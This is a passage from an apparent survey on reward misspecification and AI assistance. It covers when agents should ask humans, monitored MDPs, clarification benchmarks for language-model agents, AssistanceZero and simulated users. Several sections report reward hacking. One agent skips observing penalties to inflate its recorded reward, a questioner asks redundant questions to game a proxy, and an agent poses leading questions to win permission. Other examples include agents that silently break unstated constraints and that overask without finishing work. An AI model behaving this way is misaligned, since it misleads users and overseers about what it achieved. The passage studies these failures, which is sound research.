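| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato world | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Penalising visits beat the base policy in every case and came close to training on the true reward in traffic and insulin. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, comparing visits is equivalent to comparing actions, so the language-model row differs only in the use of $\chi^2$. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction to matter for agents that act over many turns. They chose the best penalty strengths using the true reward, which a designer would not have. The strength derived from the theory is $\sigma_{\tilde{R}}\sqrt{1-r^2}$, but calculating $r$ also requires some knowledge of the true reward. However,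 the $\chi^2$ penalty on visits worked well over a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions did.

In the pandemic experiment, the penalised policy improved on the base policy by about 1 point, whereas training on the true reward improved on it by nearly 10. If the best behaviour is far from anything the base policy does, a penalty on distance rules it out along with the reward hacking. The worst-case planner has the same problem, since it avoids the pot of gold as well as the lava. The two approaches are most similar when the planner uses its average training behaviour as the reference point, because it then falls back on imitating that behaviour.

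Staying close to a trusted policy is practical because it needs neither a list of possible objectives nor a model of how designers make mistakes. It also works when all the members of an ensemble share an error, if the error appears only in behaviour the base policy rarely shows. But the penalty for departing from the base policy stays the same when the agent gets evidence that something unfamiliar is good, unless the developers change the policy or the penalty. An agent with a belief about the objective can update that belief, and a single answer from the designer about the pot of gold could be enough to change its plan.

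## Deciding when to ask a person

Asking the designer about the pot of gold takes the designer's time, and the answer may not change what the robot does. An agent can weigh both considerations by treating a question as one more action, which does not change the world but carries a penalty and produces an observation. Boutilier includes in that penalty the user's mental effort, the time the question takes and any computation it requires.

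### The query rule

Suppose an agent must choose an action $a$ and can first ask a question with possible answers $y$. The question's value of information is the gain in expected reward from hearing the answer first:

$$\mathrm{VOI} = \sum_y P(y)\, \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[R(a;\theta) \mid y\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[R(a;\theta)\big]$$

The agent should ask if this value is greater than the cost $c$ of the question.

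Suppose an agent gives probability 0.7 to objective 1 and 0.3 to objective 2. Action A yields 10 under objective 1 and −20 under objective 2, while action B yields 4 under both. If the agent doesn't ask which objective is correct, its expected reward is $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1$ for A and 4 for B, so it should choose B. If it asks someone who is always right, it can choose A under objective 1 and B under objective 2, for an expected reward of $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 4 = 8.2$, which is 4.2 more than it would expect without asking.

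Now suppose the person answers correctly only 80% of the time. The agent hears "objective 1" with probability 0.62, which raises its belief in that objective to 0.90 and the expected reward of A to about 7.1. If it hears "objective 2", it chooses B. Before any penalty for asking, the expected reward is 5.92, which is 1.92 more than without the answer. If the penalty is 3, the agent should ask a person who is always right but not one who is right 80% of the time.

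| How often the answer is right | Expected reward after asking | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.20 | 4.20 |
| 90% | 7.06 | 3.06 |
| 80% | 5.92 | 1.92 |
| 70% | 4.78 | 0.78 |
| 60% | 4.00 | 0 |

At 60% accuracy, the question is worthless because hearing "objective 1" raises the agent's belief in that objective to only 0.78, and A is better than B only above 0.8. Even a perfectly accurate answer can be worthless. If A yielded 5 under objective 2 instead of −20, it would be the best action under both objectives, so the answer wouldn't change the agent's choice.

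### Planning several questions

The same example shows why Boutilier plans the whole series of questions. Suppose the agent can get two independent answers, each right 60% of the time. With probability 0.3, both point to objective 1. The agent's belief in objective 1 then rises to 0.84, and A is worth 5.2 compared with 4 for B. The pair of questions is therefore worth $0.3 \times 1.2 = 0.36$, although the first question alone is worth nothing. If each question subtracts 0.1 from the total value, an agent that plans ahead would ask the first, and would ask the second only if the first answer favoured objective 1, while an agent that considers one question at a time would ask neither. The gain depends on the answers being independent, but a confused person may repeat the same mistake.

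Such planning takes a lot of computation because the agent has to consider so many possible beliefs. *The Permutable POMDP* (Doshi and Roy, 2008) describes a shortcut for problems such as a robotic wheelchair finding out where its user wants to go. If all mistakes are equally bad and all requests equally easy to recognise, the decision to ask depends on how uncertain the agent is, not on which destinations it is unsure about. The planner can therefore sort the probabilities in each belief from largest to smallest and treat all beliefs with the same sorted list alike. With ten destinations, this can merge up to 3.6 million beliefs into one. Doshi and Roy acknowledge that real users forgive some mistakes more readily than others. The shortcut would not fit the example above, where wrongly choosing A loses 24 points and wrongly choosing B loses 6.

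### Paying to see the reward

In other problems the agent acts many times, and each time it can ask how well it did. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that receives a reward for every action but sees the reward only if it accepts a fixed penalty. In a clinical trial, for example, the patients' outcomes matter whether or not anyone pays for the tests that measure them.

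In the simplest version, the agent chooses $n$ times among a few options with unknown average rewards, and observing a reward carries a penalty. The agent's best strategy is to observe rewards for a while and then stop for good. If observing is not worth the penalty now, it will not be worth it at the next step, when the agent knows no more and has less time left to use what it learns.

Deciding when to stop asking is difficult. For $K$ options that each either succeed or fail, exact planning over $n$ steps involves on the order of $n^{2K}$ beliefs, which is about $10^{16}$ for two options and 10,000 steps. Estimating the value of one more observation is much easier, but an agent that does this usually stops too early, because one more reward rarely changes which option looks best. A penalty for each observation also makes learning slower in the worst case. The total loss from bad choices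 and penalties grows in proportion to $n^{2/3}$, compared with $n^{1/2}$ when observing rewards carries no penalty. To tell two nearly equal options apart, the agent has to keep taking the full penalty, even though choosing the worse one would lose it very little.

In an MDP, the agent doesn't need to ask about the rewards of states that it will visit whatever it does, such as the opening position in chess. Every policy collects those rewards, so knowing them cannot improve the agent's choices. Krueger and colleagues tested methods that estimate the value of information separately for each state. These did well in an environment with many unavoidable states, but in another they asked too often and did worse than simpler methods. Krueger and colleagues call the work preliminary, and their experiments were small. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans,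 2018) connects the problem to planning over beliefs about the unknown rewards, which would take later questions into account.

### When the reward may be out of sight

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) models agents that cannot always see their reward, such as a household robot whose owner may be out and whose sensors may be broken. The environment produces a reward for every action, and a monitor, with its own states and actions, determines whether the robot sees that reward. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, the spill is still bad, even though the robot gets no negative feedback. Active reinforcement learning is the special case in which asking always works, because one monitor action always reveals the reward (*Beyond Optimism*, 2024).

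The agent's behaviour depends heavily on how it treats a missing reward. One test used a three-by-three grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and a penalty of 10 in several other cells. Agents lost 0.2 each time they asked to see a reward. An agent that counted missing rewards as zero walked over the penalty cells without asking, and asked only when it was about to collect the goal's reward. This is reward hacking, since the agent raised its recorded reward by not looking at the penalties. A second agent learned nothing from steps with missing rewards and ended up asking at every step.

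The method that succeeded on all the grids kept an average of the rewards it had seen for each state and action, and used that average whenever a reward was missing. It learned to avoid the penalties and eventually reached the goal without asking. Parisi and colleagues prove that this method converges to an optimal policy in a finite problem under three conditions. The agent must be able to keep returning to every state, it must be possible to see every reward at least some of the time, and the monitor must never show a false reward, a condition that human feedback often fails to meet.

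If a reward is never visible, asking cannot help. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of an agent that can collect gold bars or make a move that leads to either a snake or a more valuable treasure, without ever seeing which. In the paper's approach, the agent assumes the worst, as the Lavaland robot did, and takes the gold. Another option is to generalise from feedback the agent has already received. A robot that has received negative feedback for spilling water in the kitchen could infer that spills are also bad in a room where nobody watches it. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, use function approximation to let agents generalise in this way.

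### Do language-model agents ask?

Language-model agents do not normally follow an explicit rule for when to ask a person, so researchers have to test whether they ask at sensible times. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on data-science tasks with one essential detail removed. In one original task, the agent had to predict a column called "count" in bicycle-sharing data. In the altered version, it had to predict "value", which could mean either of two columns, one of them a decoy. The researchers designed the decoys to be about as predictable as the real targets.

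Across 51 tasks of this kind, the models chose the wrong column in 39% to 63% of runs, roughly as often as a coin toss would. They mentioned the ambiguity in their final answers at most 4% of the time. Their programs ran normally, so a user would have seen no sign that anything was wrong.

These agents had nobody to ask, but they could have pointed out the problem. In another condition, each agent could ask one question of fewer than 50 words before starting, and a language model answered it truthfully. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

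| Model | Clear task | Ambiguous task | Ambiguous task with one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

The difference between the last two columns estimates the value of being able to ask, before subtracting any penalty for asking. It ranges from 0.06 to 0.20. Real users would give less reliable answers, but they might answer more than one question.

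The models were poor at recognising when to ask. A prompt that encouraged questions made them ask about clear tasks too, and 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's unnecessary questions about the prediction tasks were about style. With a prompt that discouraged questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro was close to ideal, asking in 94% of tasks with an ambiguous target and in none of the clear ones. But Stoisser and colleagues also ran 61 tasks in which the missing detail was how the work would be scored. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4 never asked about this and Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 5% of cases. No combination of model and prompt did well on both sets of tasks.

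*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a larger experiment that used seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version was complete, and in each of the other six the goal, context or a constraint was ambiguous or missing. The researchers ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in each of four harnesses, the software that manages a model's context and tools. In three of the harnesses, agents asked a question in an average of 8.5% to 10.7% of the incomplete tasks. In the fourth, they asked in 26.6%, so the same models can ask much more often without retraining.

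Nobody answered these questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answering them. They assigned each run that contained a question the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task.

| Missing from the instructions | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both | Did both, if questions had received answers (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
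| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When the instructions left out the goal, agents often failed to finish, and some stopped to ask. When the instructions left out the constraints, agents finished as often as with full instructions but almost always broke a rule, for instance by using data that the full instructions put off limits. Nobody had told them these rules, just as Alice forgot to mention lava. Answering questions would have rescued few of these runs, because agents rarely asked when constraints were unclear. Neither this experiment nor *Ambig-DS* included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so the rates for the newest models may differ.

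Models differ widely in how often they ask, even on the same tasks. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports 100 sessions with each of three models that had a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In sessions with a question, the first one came on average 43% of the way through GPT-5.2's actions and 50% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5's. By then an agent may have done a lot of work based on a wrong guess.

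Asking more often is not always better. In *LHAW* (2026), a language model judged that GPT-5.2 asked for more clarification than it needed in 38% of the trials where it asked anything. The Gemini models more often asked for too little, doing so in 31% of such trials. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured needless questions on clear tasks, since an agent could otherwise look safe by always asking. Depending on the model, between 2.6% and 17.3% of runs ended with a question and no completed work.

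### Training a model to ask better questions

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of a coding agent. They removed information from reports of software problems and had GPT-5 play the user, with access to the full report. The coding agent then tried to fix the problem using the answers.

| Who asked the questions | Problems solved | Average number of questions |
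|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | – |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Trained model | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | – |

The trained model solved three more of the 250 problems than GPT-5, a difference that could easily be chance. More importantly, it did about as well while asking 41% fewer questions.

The researchers scored each set of questions with a four-part proxy for the coding agent's success, because running the agent for every training example would have taken too much computation. The proxy penalised questions that the shortened report already answered, as well as generic or repetitive ones. It rewarded questions that the full report could answer, and gave extra credit for asking about the kinds of information most closely linked to success, such as error messages.

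This proxy was also open to reward hacking. Without the first penalty, the model could read that a build had failed with exit code 1 and then ask what the exit code was. That question is easy to answer, but the agent learns nothing new from the answer.

Leaving out the reward for asking questions the user could answer reduced success to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute the drop to useless exchanges that clutter the information the coding agent works from. A user can usually share an error message but may not know the order in which a program's internal components run. Even with the full reward, only about 37% of the trained model's questions had an answer in the full report.

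### Appealing against a task or its grader

Sometimes an agent needs to tell someone that the task itself is broken, as in Anthropic's desktop tasks with the missing login password. One proposed remedy is to give agents a right of appeal during training, so that an agent could stop at any point and claim that the task is impossible, the instructions are ambiguous or the grader is wrong. The agent would have to attach either evidence that others can check, such as proof that a file is missing, or a precise question whose answer would let it continue.

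An inexpensive automated judge would settle the obvious cases and pass the doubtful ones to more capable judges, with a person as the last judge. The trainers would reset the episode if the judges found the task impossible, and correct the reward if the judges found the grader wrong.

Agents would make endless appeals if each one earned a reward. Under the proposal, the agent instead states the probability $p$ that its appeal will succeed, and the trainers score the appeal by how accurate that estimate was. One suitable measure is the Brier score, which is a loss of $(p - y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance of success is $q$, the expected loss is

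$$(p - q)^2 + q(1 - q)$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. An agent with a 30% chance of success expects to lose 0.21 if it says 30%, and 0.57 if it says 90%.

Honest estimates do not ensure that agents appeal at the right times. An agent could make a hopeless appeal, give it a zero probability of success and lose nothing, so each appeal still needs a penalty, as in the query rule. When an agent is uncertain, it expects some loss even if its estimate is honest, and it could avoid that loss by not appealing. The proposal therefore forces appeals at random moments, includes tasks that the trainers know are impossible, and penalizes agents that should have appealed but did not.

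The agent might learn to recognise the planted tasks and appeal only on those. The scoring also rewards agents for predicting what the judges will decide, so it cannot correct an error that all the judges share. The scheme is speculative, but its simplest part, checking whether a supposedly missing file is really missing, requires little judgement.

### Questions that fail to help

The query rule treats a person's accuracy as fixed, but someone who receives dozens of requests a day may start to approve them without reading them. If accuracy drops from 80% to 60%, the value of the question in the original example falls from 1.92 to zero. An agent that asks too often can therefore make its later questions useless, and a fixed penalty per question does not account for this.

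The agent also chooses how to word the question, so it can bias the evidence it gets about the objective. Suppose a leading question gets the answer "objective 1" from 90% of people who want objective 1, but also from 70% of those who want objective 2. An agent that accounts for this and aims to serve the person gains nothing by asking, because B remains the best choice whatever the answer. But an agent rewarded for getting permission for A has an incentive to ask this way. If it takes A whenever the answer is "objective 1", the expected true reward is 2.74, less than the 4 it would get by choosing B without asking.

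Rewording the question does not help if the person does not know the answer. A user may never have considered the choice, or may lack the expertise to judge it. The agent then has to ask someone else or choose an action, such as B, that is acceptable under either objective.

An agent that sees no reason for doubt will not ask. If it is 99% sure of objective 1, it values A at 9.7, and even a perfect answer would add only 0.24. If asking loses it 0.3, it will skip the question. But if the evidence justified only 70% confidence, A is really worth 1, and asking first would have been worth 7.9 after subtracting the 0.3. An agent that gives objective 2 no probability expects no benefit from an answer, so it will not give up any value to ask. For example, a racing boat that is certain its designers want points will circle without asking.

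## Training assistants that infer a hidden goal

An assistant that followed the optimal policy for an assistance game would not need a separate rule for when to ask questions. Nobody can compute that policy for a realistic task, so researchers have looked for planning methods that need less computation and have trained neural networks to play the game in simulation.

### A cheaper planning step

In the POMDP version of a CIRL game, a coordinator chooses a robot action and a list that gives the human one action for each possible objective in $\Theta$. If $\mathcal{A}^H$ and $\mathcal{A}^R$ are the human's and the robot's sets of actions, the coordinator has $|\mathcal{A}^H|^{|\Theta|}\,|\mathcal{A}^R|$ options at every step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) showed in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the planner doesn't need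 these lists.

Their example is a human and a robot cooking together. The human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and at each step both players prepare bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing. A plan $\sigma$ for the robot consists of its next action $a^R$ and a further plan $v(a^H)$ for each action $a^H$ that the human might take. Let $\alpha_\sigma(s)$ be the expected return of that plan in state $s$, which includes $\theta$. The planner works backwards from the last step, so it already knows how the robot would respond to each human action. The human knows $\theta$, so the planner can calculate the human's best action directly:

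$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\; \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s')$$

With two recipes, the coordinator had $4^2 \times 4 = 64$ options at each step, and with ten recipes it would have about 4.2 million. The new method considers only the robot's four actions in both cases. Malik and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is still optimal, and in their experiments the method made exact solvers several orders of magnitude faster.

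The method also works for people who make mistakes. The planner replaces the maximum with an average over the human's actions, weighted by a model such as the one with reliability $\beta$. The $Q$ values in that model depend on the robot's future responses, so the human still has to anticipate what the robot will do.

Planning still takes a lot of computation because the number of plans grows very quickly with the number of steps. In the cooking game, the robot has 4 plans for the last step, 1,024 for the last two steps and about 4.4 trillion for the last three, before the planner discards those that are never best. The planner also needs a value for every possible $\theta$. Most experiments with assistance games therefore used about ten objectives or fewer, in small grid worlds.

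### A building game with a hidden blueprint

*AssistanceZero* studies a much larger game, in which an assistant helps a human build a house in a version of Minecraft. The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Only the human can see the blueprint of the finished house, which is $\theta$. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible blueprints. Each player can move, place a block or break one, which makes over 20,000 possible actions, most of them invalid at any given moment.

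The reward is the reduction in edit distance, the number of blocks that the players would still have to place or break to finish the house:

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta) = d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta)$$

A correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. (The paper prints the two distances in the opposite order, which would penalise correct blocks, but its description of the rewards agrees with the formula here.)

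The researchers used a simulated human with a fixed policy, which made the game an ordinary POMDP for the assistant. They first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that makes actions more likely when higher rewards follow them, but the resulting assistant did almost nothing. An assistant that places the right block with probability $p$ has an expected reward of $2p - 1$, which is positive only if it is right more than half the time. An untrained assistant that is right one time in ten would lose 0.8 points per block on average, while standing still loses nothing. PPO therefore learned to leave the blocks alone before it learned to predict the house. The reward was also noisy, because it included points for the simulated human's actions, which the assistant controls only indirectly.

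Rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed helped a little, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous. An assistant that earns nothing for the human's blocks may gain by preventing the human from placing them. This would be reward hacking caused by a change meant to help the assistant learn.

### Planning with predicted goals

The algorithm that worked, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the house from deciding what to build. It extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by combining a neural network with a tree search that tries out sequences of moves. This kind of search requires the result and reward of each move. In the building game, the result depends on the human's next action and the reward depends on the value of a block, and both of these depend on the blueprint, which the assistant cannot see.

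AssistanceZero's network therefore makes four predictions from the history $h$ of the game so far. Two of them, a promising action and the expected future reward, come from AlphaZero. The other two are the human's next action and the block type in each cell of the blueprint. At each simulated step, the search picks an action for the assistant, draws a human action from the predicted probabilities and adds both to the history to form $h'$. It then averages the reward over the predicted blueprints:

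$$\hat{R}(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_\theta R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\; \hat{p}(\theta \mid h')$$

Suppose the network gives one empty cell a 70% chance of being stone in the blueprint, a 20% chance of staying empty and a 10% chance of being wood. Placing stone there has an expected reward of $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. If the search simulates the human breaking a nearby stone block, the network predicts again with that action added to the history, and may lower the 70%. This lets the search account for the fact that the assistant will have more information later.

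The network stores ten probabilities for each of the 1,100 cells, or 11,000 numbers, rather than a list of the $10^{400}$ blueprints. These probabilities are enough to calculate the expected reward of placing one block, since the edit distance is a sum over cells. But they leave out connections between cells, such as the fact that a wall will be either all stone or all wood.

During training, the network learns to predict the simulator's blueprint and the simulated human's actions. It also learns to choose the same actions as the search. When the researchers removed the network's recurrent layers, which let it remember earlier steps, the assistant's contribution to the house fell from about 25% to nothing.

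### Results with simulated and real people

The researchers tested each assistant on 1,000 games with houses that had not appeared in training. The simulated human in these games imitated recorded human play.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the simulated human | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
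| PPO, best variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search after training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

With AssistanceZero, the assistant and simulated human completed more of the house, and the human did about a fifth less work. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the network had learned to choose good actions without explicitly planning ahead.

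For the remaining tests, the researchers trained the assistant with a different simulated human, which combined imitation with planning and was based on 18 recorded sessions with five people. This simulated human completed 75% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people and 41% for the version that only imitated. The new assistant built about 26% of the house and saved the simulated human around 65 actions, compared with about 4 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper.

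In a user study, 16 participants each built the same house five times, once for practice and then under four conditions in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Participants liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When they broke one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the others of the same kind.

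The study shows that a trained assistant can help people when it has to infer their goal. It does not compare assistance games with RLHF, which the researchers thought would be hard to apply because annotators cannot easily judge a single move, such as a step to the left. It also does not test for reward hacking, since the participants' goal was an exact blueprint and the reward measured it perfectly.

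### Guarantees for repeated games

AssistanceZero comes with no guarantee of how close it gets to the best possible policy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* proves one for a simpler game with $T$ rounds. In round $t$ the human sees the current objective $\theta^{(t)}$ and acts, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Their assistance regret compares the total reward with a fraction $\alpha$ of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned:

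$$\alpha \max_{\pi_H,\, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}\big) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)}\big)$$

The paper gives efficient algorithms for both players with $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 0.63. If the best pair would average 0.9 per round, the algorithms' average is guaranteed to approach at least 0.57. Over $T$ rounds, their regret grows as $T^{3/4}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$. If the players agree in advance on a code that lets the human signal a change of plan, the shortfall shrinks as $T^{-1/2}$. For 10,000 rounds, $T^{-1/4}$ is 0.1 and $T^{-1/2}$ is 0.01.

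The fraction $1 - 1/e$ comes from diminishing returns. A policy for the assistant lists one response for each human action, and the human picks the action whose response is best for the current objective. If one gesture already gets the human coffee, a second gesture that also gets coffee adds little. Efficient algorithms for problems with this structure can guarantee $1 - 1/e$ of the best value.

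No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every game, with regret that grows slowly enough to be useful, unless RP = NP. RP is a class of problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve, and most theorists expect it to be smaller than NP. This is a worst-case limit, and particular games may be much easier.

The guarantee also depends on the human following an algorithm. In every round, the human must calculate a joint plan from all the past objectives and carry out their half of it, which no ordinary user would do. The sequence of objectives must be fixed before the game starts, so the assistant's behaviour cannot affect what the human wants. The assistant also sees the true reward after each round in this variant, so it has no proxy to exploit.

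### From houses to conversations

*AssistanceZero* ends with a plan for training language models in the same way. Messages would replace the building moves, and $\theta$ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, who knows the task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. For programming, $\theta$ could be a set of tests that the code must pass. Fooling the simulated user would gain the assistant nothing, because the judge would compare the result with the task description. The assistant would also have a reason to ask questions when the user's first message left something out.

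Several groups have since built parts of this plan, and *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) comes close to all of it. The researchers extracted users' intents from real conversations with chatbots and gave each intent to a simulated user, but not to the assistant. Two language models that could see the intent scored each conversation, which lasted up to five exchanges. The researchers then trained a small assistant model (3 billion parameters) to raise that score, using a relative of PPO that did not require the assistant to state a belief about the intent or plan with one.

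For programming, *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) uses a simulated user who has the full specification of a program, while the assistant sees only the opening request. The simulated user answers questions but never pastes the specification or writes code.

Other researchers build assistants that keep an explicit belief about the goal. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) points out that CIRL requires a list of possible goals, whereas goals can emerge or change during a conversation. Its assistant keeps probabilities for goals written in ordinary language. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) define a conversational assistance game and approximate its solution without training. A language model proposes a few possible intents and scores how well each fits the conversation.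 The system then applies the query rule, using simulated answers to estimate the value of a question.

On a benchmark of household tasks, this method satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, it often correctly estimated that asking first had no advantage. Ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased. The method's probabilities are a language model's verbal judgements, and its reward estimates also come from a language model, so both can be wrong.

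### New proxies in the simulation

Training in simulation maximises

$$\hat{J}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim D,\; a^H \sim \hat{\pi}_H}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the distribution of sampled goals and $\hat{\pi}_H$ is the simulated human. Within the simulation, the sampled $\theta$ is the true objective. For real users, $\hat{J}$ is itself a proxy, and the assistant can raise it by exploiting anything about the goals or the simulated human that does not hold outside.

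The mix of goals given to simulated users can lead an assistant to stop asking what users want. Suppose 90% of simulated users want option 1, the rest want option 2, and the right choice earns 1 point. An assistant that always picks option 1 averages 0.9. If asking deducts 0.15 points and always gets a true answer, an assistant that asks averages 0.85, so training favours the one that never asks. If real users are evenly split, the assistant that never asks averages 0.5, and the one that asks would still average 0.85.

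Suh and colleagues showed that the choice of simulated user can affect whether training helps real people. They trained one assistant with a language model prompted to play a user, and another with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages. Everything else was the same, and 283 people then compared the results. They preferred the second assistant to the untrained model 58% of the time. They preferred the first to the untrained model only 51% of the time, no better than chance, even though it had earned higher proxy rewards in training.

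On a benchmark of real tasks, increasing model size helped the fine-tuned simulator but not the role-playing model. One reason may be that developers train language models to be good assistants, which makes them unusually cooperative users. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes a coding problem where GPT-4o, playing the user, gave such clear and direct instructions that the assistant succeeded. A model trained to imitate real users was less helpful and gave a more realistic picture of the assistant's abilities.

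Conversation also adds a third proxy, the judge. A computer can calculate the edit distance to a blueprint exactly, but only a judge can say whether an essay meets a user's intent. Suh and colleagues used a different set of judges for the benchmark because an assistant can learn the biases of the judges that train it. The plan therefore protects against deception only while the judge is harder to fool than the user. Hidden tests have a similar weakness, since code can pass every test and still fail to do what the user wanted.

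Some designs have none of this protection. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) uses simulated users that rate each response from their own point of view, and trains the assistant to maximise its average rating. An answer that only looks good to the simulated user can therefore get as high a rating as one that is good.

### Earning reward without inferring the goal

Even if the goals, the simulated human and the judge were perfect, a high score would not prove that the assistant infers what people want. AssistanceZero's response to corrections could come from inferring a new blueprint or from a simpler rule, such as removing every block that matches the one the human just broke. Both would do well on ordinary houses, but the rule would fail for someone who wanted to replace a single block with a window.

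AssistanceZero learns to predict the blueprint, and its search uses that prediction during training. Once the search is off, nothing forces the network to use the prediction when it chooses an action. The experiments with PPO show that training an assistant to predict the blueprint doesn't always help it build. With this extra training, the share of the house that the best PPO assistant built fell from 7.2% to 2.8%.

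*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) measures an agent's reward separately from its knowledge of the hidden state. In one task, a string of 0s and 1s appears one symbol at a time. The agent chooses about half of the symbols, and the rest are random. It earns a reward at the end if the number of 1s is even. The hidden state is whether the count so far is even or odd. Because the rules are known, Allchin can calculate the best possible score and check the true state at every step. Allchin then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the state from the agent's network.

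He tested 153 randomly generated tasks of this type. In 103, no symbol leads from two different states to the same one, so the agent must track the entire sequence. In the other 50, some symbols do, and the agent often needs only the recent symbols.

| Outcome after training | Agent must track the whole sequence | Some symbols merge states |
|---|---|---|
| Probe could not recover the state | 86 | 20 |
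| State recovered, but low reward | 8 | 13 |
| State recovered and high reward | 9 | 17 |

The networks could represent the state, since they learned it almost perfectly when Allchin trained them on the correct answers, but they usually failed to learn it from reward alone. In the even-or-odd task, a single random symbol later in the sequence makes both outcomes equally likely, so the final reward gives no information about whether an earlier choice was good.

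Most agents that failed to learn the state also had low scores. Only 2 of the 106 agents in the first row reached 85% of the best possible score. If this pattern held for assistants, a high score would be fairly good evidence that an assistant had inferred the hidden goal.

There are reasons to doubt that it does. The hidden state in these tasks follows with certainty from the symbols the agent has seen, so the agent needs to remember and calculate but never has to weigh uncertain evidence. A user's goal can rarely be deduced this way from what the user has said. Allchin also selected tasks in which random play does clearly worse than the best play, whereas an assistant can be useful while knowing very little about the goal. For example, digging the foundation in the building game requires almost no knowledge of the blueprint. The random tasks had at most seven states, and a small trial with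 language models found no agent that earned a high reward without the state.

The testing method carries over better than the numbers. Allchin also changed the part of a network's activity that represented the state and checked whether the agent's next action changed to match. In one task where the probe could read the state, the action changed to match in 4% to 47% of cases, depending on the training run, compared with 4% to 7% for random changes. Some agents therefore seemed to represent the state without using it much.

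Researchers could test an assistant in the same way. In a simulation with only a few possible goals, they could compute the correct belief by Bayes' rule, look for it in the network, and check whether altering it changes the assistant's behavior. They would not have the true $\theta$ for real users, so an assistant could pass this test in simulation and still misjudge what users want.

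## Wrong assumptions about the objective or the person

An assistant that keeps an explicit belief about what a person wants, and updates it exactly by Bayes' rule, can still become certain of something false. This happens when its hypothesis space leaves out the true objective, or when its model of the person does not allow for how they actually behave.

### Certainty about a falsehood

Suppose a hotel-recommending assistant's model assumes that users are either frugal and accept 30% of its recommendations, or comfort-loving and accept 80%. The real user cares mostly about quiet, which the model leaves out, and accepts 60%.

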